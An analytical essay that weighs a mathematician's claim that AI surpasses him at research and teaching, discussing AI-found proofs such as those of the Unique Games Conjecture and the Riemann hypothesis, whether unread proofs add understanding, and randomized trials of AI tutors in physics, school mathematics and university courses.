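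Klainerman, writing in October after OpenAI's mass release, makes the fullest case for this exception. Established fields suit AI because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and written down many methods. He argues that success there doesn't show that AI can create new concepts or new fields. That is correct, but such success doesn't show that AI is unable to create them either. He also argues that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first produced an idea. This is less convincing, because students also learn largely from finished texts, and AI companies also train their models on the models' own attempts at problems.

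One case from the autumn does compare AI alone with AI and people together. The KLS conjecture, from 1995, says that when a convex body is cut in two, the best flat cut is worse than the best cut of any shape by at most a fixed factor, however many dimensions the body has. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) describes how two Microsoft researchers used AI agents to explore more than a hundred approaches. The agents helped find a promising criterion. The researchers then noticed that they could apply it repeatedly, improving their estimate each time, and this led to a proof. Attempts without people failed on a comparable budget.

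This only slightly supports the word "independently" in Borcherds's exception. The evidence comes from one problem with one budget, and the idea people supplied was a clever way of using a criterion, which falls short of a new theory.

### A code nobody recognised

The best evidence on the other side is the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains it as a colouring problem. You have a network and a set of colours. Each link has a rule that determines the colour of one end once you have coloured the other. The rules may conflict, and you want to satisfy as many as possible.

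Suppose you know that either 99% of the rules can hold at once or fewer than 1% can. Khot conjectures that, with enough colors, telling which is true is still as hard as solving the hardest puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. If he is right, a single standard method called semidefinite programming is the best available for many different problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018).

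The AI proof turns the switch-setting puzzle 3-SAT into a network of this sort. To do so, it has to encode possible answers as long tables with so much redundancy that a few random checks will expose a fake. The checks use noise, meaning they look up two slightly different positions and compare the results. It is hard to find noise that almost never changes the result in a genuine table but often changes it in a fake one.

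*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes how the model managed it. Other researchers had suggested in 2018 that more complicated tests might work, but couldn't fit them into a complete proof. The model kept the simple test and an existing theorem about it, and changed the code and the noise. In the new code, the noise alters an honest result as rarely as you like, but disturbs any sufficiently rich family of linear patterns at least one time in eight. The existing theorem then supplies the rest of the proof.

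Xie found no earlier construction like it and rates it as new. Dana Moshkovitz agrees, saying in messages Aaronson published that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", although she still suspects there may be a proof with a more natural code.

That is a high standard of novelty. *The next Fourier transform* (2026) counts an idea as the invention of a new way to represent things only if it is new to mathematics, not just to the prompt, the conversation or the problem's own field. As far as anyone knows, the code is new to mathematics, so AI no longer only rearranges ideas it has read.

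It still isn't obvious that the code is a theory. Gangloff conjectures that current models search for objects of a type that somebody has already fixed, such as a set with a certain property or a better construction of a known kind. Alan Turing, by contrast, decided in 1936 that a clerk following a rulebook could be a mathematical object. The Unique Games code fits Gangloff's account of the models fairly well. It is a very strange code, but researchers had been designing codes with noise tests for decades. Borcherds introduced a new type of object when he defined vertex algebras in 1986.

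Gangloff also noted in August that nearly all the headline results from AI were *witnesses*, meaning single examples that settle a question, such as a counterexample. This was out of date within three months, because the proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are not witnesses. His point about types of object has held up better.

### Looking for a theory in the October release

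Xie looked for new devices in the proofs from 38 of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release, chosen because their problems were prominent. Xie judged eleven of the 38 to be simply "new". Most of the others combine known tools in a new way, or mix such combinations with new devices. In one, the model uses a 1983 theorem about maps between spaces to settle a famous question about a group.

A device starts to become part of a theory when other people reuse it, and this has already happened to at least one of the model's devices. The model had proved a lemma to show that certain circuits three layers deep need a very large number of components. Within a few weeks, Xie reported using the lemma to get a similar bound for circuits of every fixed depth.

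But Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, two ideas that reorganised large parts of geometry and number theory. This fits what Borcherds said about AI and is the closest thing to a systematic check of it. An AI did the readings, and Xie calls the verdicts on novelty provisional, so it would be unwise to rely on any single verdict.

There are two better reasons for caution. OpenAI had given the model problems to solve, and people who need a proof within a few hours don't usually found a new subject. We also don't know what the model would produce if somebody asked it to develop a theory and gave it as much computing time as it had for these problems.

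The other reason is that the survey describes the release as it stood on 11 October, five days after publication. Somebody who gave Borcherds's four pages on vertex algebras a similar reading in 1986 might well have classed them as clever devices. So the 722 manuscripts could contain the beginnings of a theory that nobody has recognised yet. It would be odd to credit AI with a theory on those grounds, but the fact that nobody has found one doesn't show that there isn't one.

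Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* quotes a more enthusiastic judge, Amnon Shashua, who says that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose for its proof that VP and VNP are different. Shashua isn't a neutral observer, because he runs an AI start-up that works on mathematical problems. Even if he is right, choosing surprising tools is closer to making Sanderson's connections between mountains than to building a new theory.

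### Can AI tell which questions are worth asking?

Building a theory requires judging which ideas deserve years of work before they produce any results. The mathematician who wrote the commentary for CNA doubts that current models can do this. His example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build a good image from far fewer scans. Inventing it took new mathematics and the right questions, and he believes today's AI would not have known how to ask them. This is an experienced mathematician's opinion rather than a test result.

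Xie reports a small piece of evidence against this exception. According to the summary of the model's reasoning, the Unique Games Conjecture came up as a subgoal of a prompt about semidefinite programming, so the model seems to have chosen it on its own as worth proving. It was a good choice, but the conjecture was already famous, and finding a useful question in the literature is easier than thinking of a new one.

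A proper test could show a model pairs of research proposals and ask which in each pair would turn out better. It would need many pairs, since someone guessing by coin toss on a hundred pairs has about a 1 in 35 chance of getting at least sixty right. Experts would also have to supply the answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Letting the model run experiments and revise its choices as results came in would avoid that problem, but it would be less like building theories, because there is no ready-made score for a new definition.

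### Decades to find out

Some people think theory-building will be hard for AI because feedback is so slow. A program can check a proof in Lean in minutes or hours, so a company can train a model by letting it attempt many proofs and rewarding the ones that work. Finding out whether a new concept is any good can take a century, according to a chapter heading in Patel's interview with Sanderson. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* (2026) gives the example of the solar system, where the theory we now consider better made worse predictions for a long time. Klainerman asks what the "loss function", the measure of error that training reduces, would be for discovering calculus.

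This explains well why AI has improved faster at proofs, but it has a serious weakness as an argument that AI can't build theories, because people don't get the feedback either. Galois died at twenty, long before groups were widely used. Mathematicians who invent a concept rely on quicker signs, such as whether it simplifies a proof they already have or explains two facts that seemed unrelated. Vertex algebras helped prove moonshine after six years and helped win Borcherds a Fields Medal after twelve, but he presumably had a fair idea well before then that they were interesting.

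A model could use the same quick signs by proposing a definition and scoring it by how much follows from it. Gangloff considers this possibility and thinks the scoring is the easy part. He thinks the hard part is deciding what kind of thing to propose, which would mean that the long wait isn't the obstacle.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that solving hard problems requires new concepts. Gangloff treats this as one of the main sources of new concepts in mathematics. The Unique Games code is an example, as are generalized Kac–Moody algebras, which Borcherds developed because his candidates for the moonshine proof didn't fit the old definition. If AI keeps proving difficult conjectures, it will also produce more new objects without being asked.

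Moonshine is also a case where this reply fails. Borcherds came up with the definition of a vertex algebra before the proof that needed it, by studying odd examples that interested him. Other theories come from organizing known results. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this can itself require new concepts and change which questions mathematicians in a field care about, as happened when algebraic geometers adopted the theory of schemes. A model that stops when it has a proof will miss both routes. Klainerman hopes to take over at that point, by finding the essential ideas in an AI proof and developing them into something broader.

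Borcherds's exception still holds, in a modest form. AI has invented new mathematical devices, at least one of which astonished an expert, but nobody has yet identified a theory built by AI that compares with vertex algebras. "Weak" is a fair description of that record, but it's less clear that it describes AI's ability, because almost all the evidence comes from models working on other tasks.

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on mathematics written before 1986, give it the Conway–Norton conjecture and a lot of time, and see whether it came up with anything like a vertex algebra. A proof by an entirely different method would also be interesting, but somebody would have to decide whether that method was a theory or only a long ad hoc argument.

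## Whether producing a proof is the same as understanding it

Someone could accept every AI proof of 2026 as correct and still deny that AI is better than Borcherds at research, if they don't think the purpose of research is to produce proofs. William Thurston, who also won the Fields Medal, gave the classic version of this view in a 1994 essay. He wrote that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs" (quoted in The New Indian Express). He called what mathematicians produce "human understanding" (reprinted in Collas, 2026).

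On this view, mathematicians still have a lot to do after somebody proves a theorem. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) calls this work "digestion". Other people absorb the proof and find new uses for its ideas, which makes the next advance possible.

In 1994, nearly every hard proof came from a person who understood it, so counting proofs was a fair way to estimate understanding. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that this stopped working once AI made proofs abundant. He and 24 other Fields Medalists had already said much the same in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration issued on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. A Chinese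 summary, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), explains that famous problems used to serve as landmarks. Solving one usually meant that somebody had found a new idea, which others then simplified, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it from a textbook.

The declaration came two months before the podcast, so it isn't a reply to Borcherds. Applied to his claim, though, it gives an argument with three steps:

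1. The aim of mathematical research is human understanding.
2. A proof that nobody has read adds very little to human understanding.
3. So AI is not yet better than Borcherds at research, however many proofs it produces.

### Is understanding the aim?

Timothy Gowers, who won his Fields Medal in the same year as Borcherds, refused to sign the declaration partly because he doubts the first premise. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means. Gowers doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

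There is also some reason to doubt mathematicians when they say they are after understanding. A mathematician writing in Boston Review thinks that colleagues use the word partly because it sounds more respectable than "play". In one year, nine in ten grant proposals from the writer's department had some form of "understand" in their abstracts.

Universities have paid for output as well as understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that departments count papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it. This is a fair complaint about departments, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a department that counts papers can still be meant to produce understanding, just as a hospital that counts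 operations is still meant to make people healthier.

The best defence of the premise doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that you can't separate understanding from usefulness, because people who lack the understanding can't work out which question they need to ask mathematicians. This shows that research needs understanding, but not that understanding is its only aim. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because a true statement can be useful before anybody knows why it is true.

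So the first premise is too strong. But it is hard to deny that understanding is a large part of the aim of mathematics, and for many mathematicians the main part, and this weaker premise is enough for the argument to proceed.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of the second premise because nearly all mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, and they had written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow from it. Turning those conditional results into theorems was very valuable, but people had hoped mainly for the method of proof. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

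Levent Alpöge released Lean code on 20 November rather than an ordinary paper. It ran to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many outlets, including CNA, repeated the figure. Three days later he said it had been a joke. He added that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", as quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. We therefore can't judge how hard the argument is from the length.

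On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions they had made with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Published figures for the proof's length differ mostly because they describe different versions. The 76,000-line version is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original and about as long as the Lean proof that VP and VNP are different, whose accompanying paper is only seventy pages long. A readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not have to be huge either, though lines of Lean are a poor guide to pages of English.

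One independent program checked and accepted the original version of the proof in under 28 minutes, but understanding it takes much longer, even for Alpöge, who directed the search. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has a limited command of some of the number theory it used.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has probably done the most in public to change this. With help from Claude and two other AI systems, he has written a 265-page account of the ideas, but it still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Defector reports that Fields Medalists are starting to understand the proof, but doesn't name any. Nobody seems to have claimed to understand the whole proof.

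Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares proofs to directions. Ordinary directions tell you to go down one street and turn left at another, and you learn the route. A Lean proof is more like being told to pick up your left foot, move it six inches, and avoid the pebble, which would get you there without teaching you the route.

However, a short proof isn't always better. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, also discusses the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is a few lines long. Anyone with the right training can check it, but she thinks it teaches us essentially nothing. The second premise is therefore more accurate as a claim about proofs that nobody has digested, whether or not anybody has read them.

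### Is it strip-mining?

The New Indian Express quotes Tao as saying of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." He compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable and leaves the land barren. The quotation comes from an opinion column that gives no source for it, so the wording may be inexact, and he may not have been talking about this proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports a milder-sounding view, that the proof will take time to digest but there is at least a human author to consult.

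One of the comparison's two claims is that people have learned very little from the proof. This was surely true in the first few days, but that could change at any time. James Maynard, another Fields Medalist, thinks the proof could rank among the "absolute pinnacles" of mathematics once people understand it properly.

The other claim is that there will be less to learn there in future, because nobody will struggle with the problem any more. Gowers gives an example of what such a struggle can produce. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking the gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant row, in which every number is n! (here 3 × 2 × 1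 = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better.

An AI proof doesn't stop anyone from working to understand the result, but it removes most of the glory, which some people need to keep going for years. There can still be more to discover afterwards, as one case shows. In the summer of 2026 Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made a big advance on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the advance by a more intuitive route and went further than Claude had, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. He compares Claude to heavy machinery that pulls the treasure out of an archaeological site, while people dig carefully because they want to know how it got there.

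### Who does the digesting?

The argument assumes that AI only produces proofs, but Claude also shortened the Riemann proof within five days of its release. When a person cuts a proof to a fraction of its length and it still holds, we normally conclude that they know which steps matter. The inference is weaker for Claude, because Lean rejects any cut that breaks the proof, so a model could shorten it considerably by trial and error. Rubinstein's use of AI to write up the ideas for human readers is closer to what Thurston meant, although Rubinstein is in charge of that project and it isn't finished.

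People can also digest AI proofs quickly, as the simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the specialists' reactions to the Unique Games proof suggest. But these two results attracted many capable readers at once, and the Riemann proof is an extreme case, so none of the three is a good basis for judging everything AI did in 2026. The day after OpenAI's October release, Goldberg wrote that it remained to be seen whether its manuscripts contained any readable proofs that lead to understanding.

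The medalists argued that AI's ideas come alive only if mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject. That's also true of human ideas. The person who discovers a proof has never had to do all of that work, so it's a little unfair to require it of AI.

Much human mathematics is also hard to understand. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, which includes the Monster as one of exactly 26 exceptions. The proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, but mathematicians use the theorem anyway. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Peter Scholze, who later signed the declaration, asked experts in computer-checked proof in 2020 to verify one of his arguments because nobody else knew the area well enough. They took half a year to confirm that he was right.

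These examples show that research can be very good with hardly any readers, but not that it can be good with none. Scholze understood his proof and wanted to know whether it was correct, whereas Alpöge knew his was correct but didn't fully understand it.

### Twenty minutes on camera

Theoretical computer scientists have started asking authors to show that they understand their own papers. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, now requires every submission to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears and explains the work. Authors may use AI to write the paper and prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

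The committee's reasons, given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, are that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, and that people who do so can't answer basic questions at a conference. The committee also limited each author to five papers and made the submissions public, with authors' names. Even so, the public list for 2027 reached 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The list showed 1,665 before the videos were due, so some papers may have dropped out since.

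We can't tell from the doubling how many of the papers AI wrote. The rules are more informative, because they show that people who could have settled for correct proofs still want somebody who can explain them. But the rules can't show that AI is worse at explaining, because they require a human speaker, so even a model that gave a perfect talk would fail.

### Better at which research?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if AI contributed less to human understanding than Borcherds does, because he said that AI was better than *him*. One proof that nobody has digested may add very little, but AI produced hundreds of results in a few months, and people have already learned something from several of them. A professor's ordinary year of work may not add much either. Nobody has measured these contributions, and it isn't obvious how anyone would.

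Borcherds's claim is true if research means settling open questions with correct proofs, which is probably what he meant, since the evidence he mentioned on the podcast was several hundred solved problems. The claim is still open if research means adding to what people understand. AI may well have added more to people's understanding in 2026 than Borcherds did, but it has not yet given them anything as useful to think with as vertex algebras, which mathematicians have had forty years to digest.

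## Whether AI teaches mathematics better than a professor

According to Krone, Borcherds thinks AI is the better teacher because it is more patient than he is and better at getting the material across. He has taught for decades, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he can't tell from teaching his own classes how much his students would have learned from AI.

A mathematics professor's teaching includes at least five tasks:

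- explaining the material
- finding out what a particular student has misunderstood
- getting students to do the work
- assessing what they have learned
- training research students

His reasons are about explaining mathematics. Patience also helps to find misunderstandings, because it can take many questions to discover where somebody went wrong. Krone does not report him saying whether AI is better at getting students to work, assessing them or supervising a doctorate.

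Borcherds now gives credit for completing homework and bases grades mainly on in-person exams because AI can answer his assignments, according to NDTV's *California Professor Stops Grading Homework After Spotting Students' Growing Reliance On AI*. This shows that AI can do the students' part of the course, but not that it can do the professor's.

### An AI tutor against human teachers

The trial that comes closest to testing his claim took place in a Harvard physics course for life scientists in autumn 2023. Gregory Kestin, who taught the course, and his colleague Kelly Miller studied 194 students over two weeks. Half learned one topic in class while the other half learned it at home from an AI tutor, and the following week they swapped. The classes were a tough comparison because they used active learning instead of lectures, with students working on problems together while the instructor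 gave feedback.

Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that students averaged 4.4 on a short test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, and that they gained about twice as much from the AI lesson. Those figures imply a starting score of about 2.8, so the AI lesson added 1.6 points and the class 0.8. In a later conference summary, Miller and Kestin describe the gains as approaching one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An average student who improves by one standard deviation overtakes about a third of the class.

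That is a big effect, but it comes from two lessons, and the students took the tests immediately afterwards. Kestin also built much of his own teaching into the tutor. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* explains that he gave it the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He told it to be brief, to reveal one step at a time, and to make students try a problem before it showed them the answer. The researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them on Zoom. So the trial compares two ways of delivering Kestin's teaching, and students learned more from the AI version.

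Kestin doesn't want the tutor to replace classes. He thinks it is best at introducing a topic before class. When he tried it as a homework assistant, he found it promising for basic problems but not for advanced ones. He and Miller later tested a course in which students learned the core material from AI and then brought their questions to class. These students reported more engagement and motivation than those who started with a human instructor, according to Harvard Gazette (2025).

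The other direct comparison with human teachers is in school mathematics. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When they got a question wrong on Eedi's website, 91 pupils received a prewritten hint and the other 74 entered a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, chosen at random for each chat.

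| | Correct on second attempt | Correct on first question of next topic |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM, with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |

Success on the next topic is the better sign of learning, since the pupil had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points on this measure, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. A human tutor read every message LearnLM wrote before the pupil saw it, and edited or rewrote about a quarter of them, so we can't tell how well LearnLM would have done alone. The human tutors had to type in a chat window, so they lost some of the advantages of being in the same room as a child.

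Pardos and Bhandari (2024) had already found something similar in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people. ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems led to slightly larger learning gains than human tutors' hints, but the difference could have been due to chance. Overall, AI seems able to explain school and introductory university material about as well as a good human tutor, and perhaps better, when someone competent has set it up.

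### Better practice, worse tests

Testing students while they still have AI can easily make it look like a better teacher than it is. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) avoided this by testing nearly a thousand pupils again without it. The trial consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

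Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. Others used GPT-4 with safeguards, which told it to give hints and withhold the answer. The rest had no AI. If you set the results of the pupils without AI at 100, the others look like this:

| | Practice problems | Later test, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 227 | about 100 |

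Pupils had the chatbot during practice but not during the test, so only the test scores measure what they could do alone. If a pupil asks for the next step and copies it down, the practice score goes up but the pupil hasn't practised finding the step. Enough pupils with the ordinary chatbot seem to have done this to leave the group worse off than if they had never had it. The safeguards removed most of the harm. Pupils whose chatbot had them did more than twice as well in practice as those who worked alone, but only matched them on the test, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out.

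Even high-achieving pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Students who say that AI explains things better than their professor may therefore be wrong about how much the explanations taught them.

The same thing can happen within a single sitting. In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and just over half had an assistant that gave a solution if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a harm of about 0.42 standard deviations across a series of trials with 1,222 participants, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than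 hints. But participants chose what to ask for, and those who wanted solutions may have been less motivated to begin with.

Most of this evidence is about school mathematics, which is far from what Borcherds teaches. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment, in a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers gave 75 students an AI chatbot and a tool that commented on draft proofs, and gave another 78 students access only after the next exam. The students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the exam, which they took without AI, they scored about 2.5 points lower after adjustment for their earlier results. That drop could be due to chance, but the exam results showed no sign of a benefit.

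Once everyone had access, every extra 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot were associated with a score about three points lower on the next exam. The chatbot may not have caused the lower scores, since struggling students ask for more help, but the association remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for earlier marks and confidence. They found no such association for the tool that commented on drafts, which students could use only after attempting a proof.

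Other trials suggest that making students struggle first isn't always best. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for a test on an economics text. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. The difference may be that these students had a text to understand rather than exercises to hand in, so there was less work AI could do for them.

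*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used the same mathematics website with or without an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. A week later they scored about three percentage points higher on a question of a type they had practised, but only if the website had also required three correct answers in a row before they could move on, and even that gain was only marginally significant.

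### Professors who build their own AI

The best result for AI at universities comes from a trial that did not replace professors with AI, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics, probability and optimization. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

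Instructors built practice tutors, coaching agents that answered questions with questions, and simulated companies for students to interview. Scores on supervised in-person exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations compared with classes on the waiting list. That is enough to move an average student past roughly a tenth of the class, and well above the median effect of 0.10 in school trials. However, the estimates are so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero. Students were no more engaged or satisfied than before.

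This is good evidence that a professor with AI teaches better than the same professor without it. It is less relevant to Borcherds's claim, because every class still had a professor who chose the tools, wrote their instructions and kept adjusting them. One instructor never released the planned AI agents because their answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to fix them. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Friedli and Sotnikova, 2026) reports a survey of 105 calculus students at the Swiss university EPFL who had used an AI assistant. They liked getting answers immediately, but still relied on the instructor's checks before trusting them.

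However, Borcherds could reply that somebody only has to design the AI tutor once. If Kestin's instructions work at Harvard, other universities can copy them without each needing someone to write their own. Li and colleagues attribute their good results to instructors knowing their own students. If they're right, copying would be less effective, but they didn't test a copied tutor against a custom one.

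### The tutors were old models

All of these trials tested models from before the leap that Borcherds saw in the summer of 2026:

- The Harvard and Turkish students used versions of GPT from 2023.
- LearnLM was an adaptation of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the trial ended in June 2025.
- The Carnegie Mellon students used GPT-4o and o1-preview, in versions from August and September 2024.
- The Tennessee trial took place in March 2026, and the last classes in the 19-university trial were that spring.

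So the tutors in the most famous trials were about three years behind the models of late 2026, and those at Carnegie Mellon were about two years behind. AI improved greatly at mathematics over a similar period. When Michael Brenner taught a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard in autumn 2023, AI could solve only 30 to 50 percent of the problems from the first three weeks. By spring 2025 it solved the hardest ones, according to Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz*. A year and a half later, models were settling open problems. We would have learned very little about the AI Borcherds had in mind from a trial of GPT-4 as a tutor for graduate number theory.

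It's less clear that models that are better at mathematics are also better at teaching it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many trials, found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One possible reason is that the students' tasks were easy enough for either model. In an advanced course the stronger model should have an advantage, because it will make fewer mistakes and can follow an unusual argument. But it will also be better at doing the homework, so GPT-6 would have made it even easier for the Turkish pupils to avoid thinking.

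### Which parts of the job has AI taken over?

Borcherds is probably right that AI explains mathematics better than he does. AI can answer at midnight, explain the same thing six times, and adjust to one student, while a lecturer has to choose one speed for everybody. In the 19-university trial, one instructor noticed that fewer students came to office hours. The case is strongest for a student with a definite question about standard material. Planning a whole course is harder because someone has to decide what to leave out and how to order the rest. A chapter of Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson is about why learning will still depend on people for that sort of selection. Borcherds's recorded lecture courses would make a good, inexpensive comparison, but nobody seems to have tried it.

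The evidence that AI can find a pupil's misunderstandings is weaker than it looks. Eedi's multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a known misconception, and the system gave LearnLM that information. LearnLM only had to correct the misconception, which is easier than finding it.

At Carnegie Mellon the chatbot had to find a student's mistake itself and failed. The student was counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. You can choose the jacks in 6 ways and the other three cards, from the 48 that aren't jacks, in 17,296 ways, which gives 103,776 hands. The student instead chose three different ranks for the other cards and then a suit for each, which gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480. This misses the 19,296 hands in which two or more of the other cards share a rank, such as two jacks, two sevens and a king. The chatbot wrongly told the student that the method counted some hands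 more than once.

A model from late 2026 would almost certainly get this right. But Kestin's reservation was that a human teacher knows more about the student, including what happened in class last week and which comparisons might help. A model could have some of that information if given the student's past work, so this looks like a temporary advantage for professors.

Professors still seem to be better than AI at getting students to work. LearnLM's most common fault, which prompted 44% of the tutors' edits, was continuing to ask questions after a pupil had run out of patience. Kestin's students had appointments on Zoom, but use was optional at the 19 universities, where one instructor found that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

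Part of a professor's advantage is the authority to set deadlines and exams. But a good professor can also change the kind of work students do. When AI could do all of Brenner's problems, he asked his students to invent their own, have a classmate check them, and see whether a good model could solve them. They produced nearly 700. According to MIT News, an MIT committee argued in August 2026 that learning works when it is "both challenging and social", and gave the example of working through a proof with a study group. An AI tutor can be challenging, but it is more doubtful that it can make students feel that other people expect something of them.

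So far AI has mostly made it harder to assess students. According to Higher Ed Dive, the MIT committee's answer includes having students write by hand in class early in a project, with regular deadlines and feedback at each stage. This takes more of an instructor's time, although AI could provide some of the feedback, as it did on the draft proofs at Carnegie Mellon. None of these trials compared AI's marking with a professor's. AI seems likely to be the better marker in mathematics because it can check proofs, but a university will still need someone in the exam room to make sure students do their own work.

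**Training research students.** No trial has compared AI with a leading mathematician at teaching advanced students or tested it as a doctoral supervisor. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the mathematician Matt Baker, who writes in a blog post, *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), that AI has given him a better understanding of mathematical ideas that interest him. But he already knows which ideas are interesting and what to ask about them, which a new doctoral student is supposed to learn from a supervisor.

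Borcherds's own doctorate shows why it's hard to measure what a supervisor contributes. John Conway may have taught him a great deal, or he may mainly have introduced a very able student to a very good problem, the moonshine conjecture. AI could perhaps do either. A doctorate takes several years, so even a trial that had started on the day of the podcast would not produce results until about 2031, when the model it tested would be very old.

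## What follows from being outperformed

Borcherds concludes that because AI outperforms him, there is no reason to employ him. He also concludes that nothing very bad has happened, because n people were always better than him at mathematics and AI makes it n plus one.

The two conclusions are hard to reconcile. Universities employed Borcherds for decades while those n people were around, so being worse than somebody can't be enough reason for him to lose his job. If AI just adds one to the n, Berkeley has as much reason to employ him as it ever had. The first conclusion follows only if AI differs from the n people in some way that matters.

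### Ten proofs or twenty lessons

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that a country can gain from trade even if its neighbour produces everything more efficiently. The argument works just as well for a person and a machine. Here is what each might produce in an hour, with made-up numbers:

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, if it makes only proofs | 10 | 1 |
| Lessons, if it gives only lessons | 20 | 5 |
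| Proofs lost for each lesson given | 1/2 | 1/5 |

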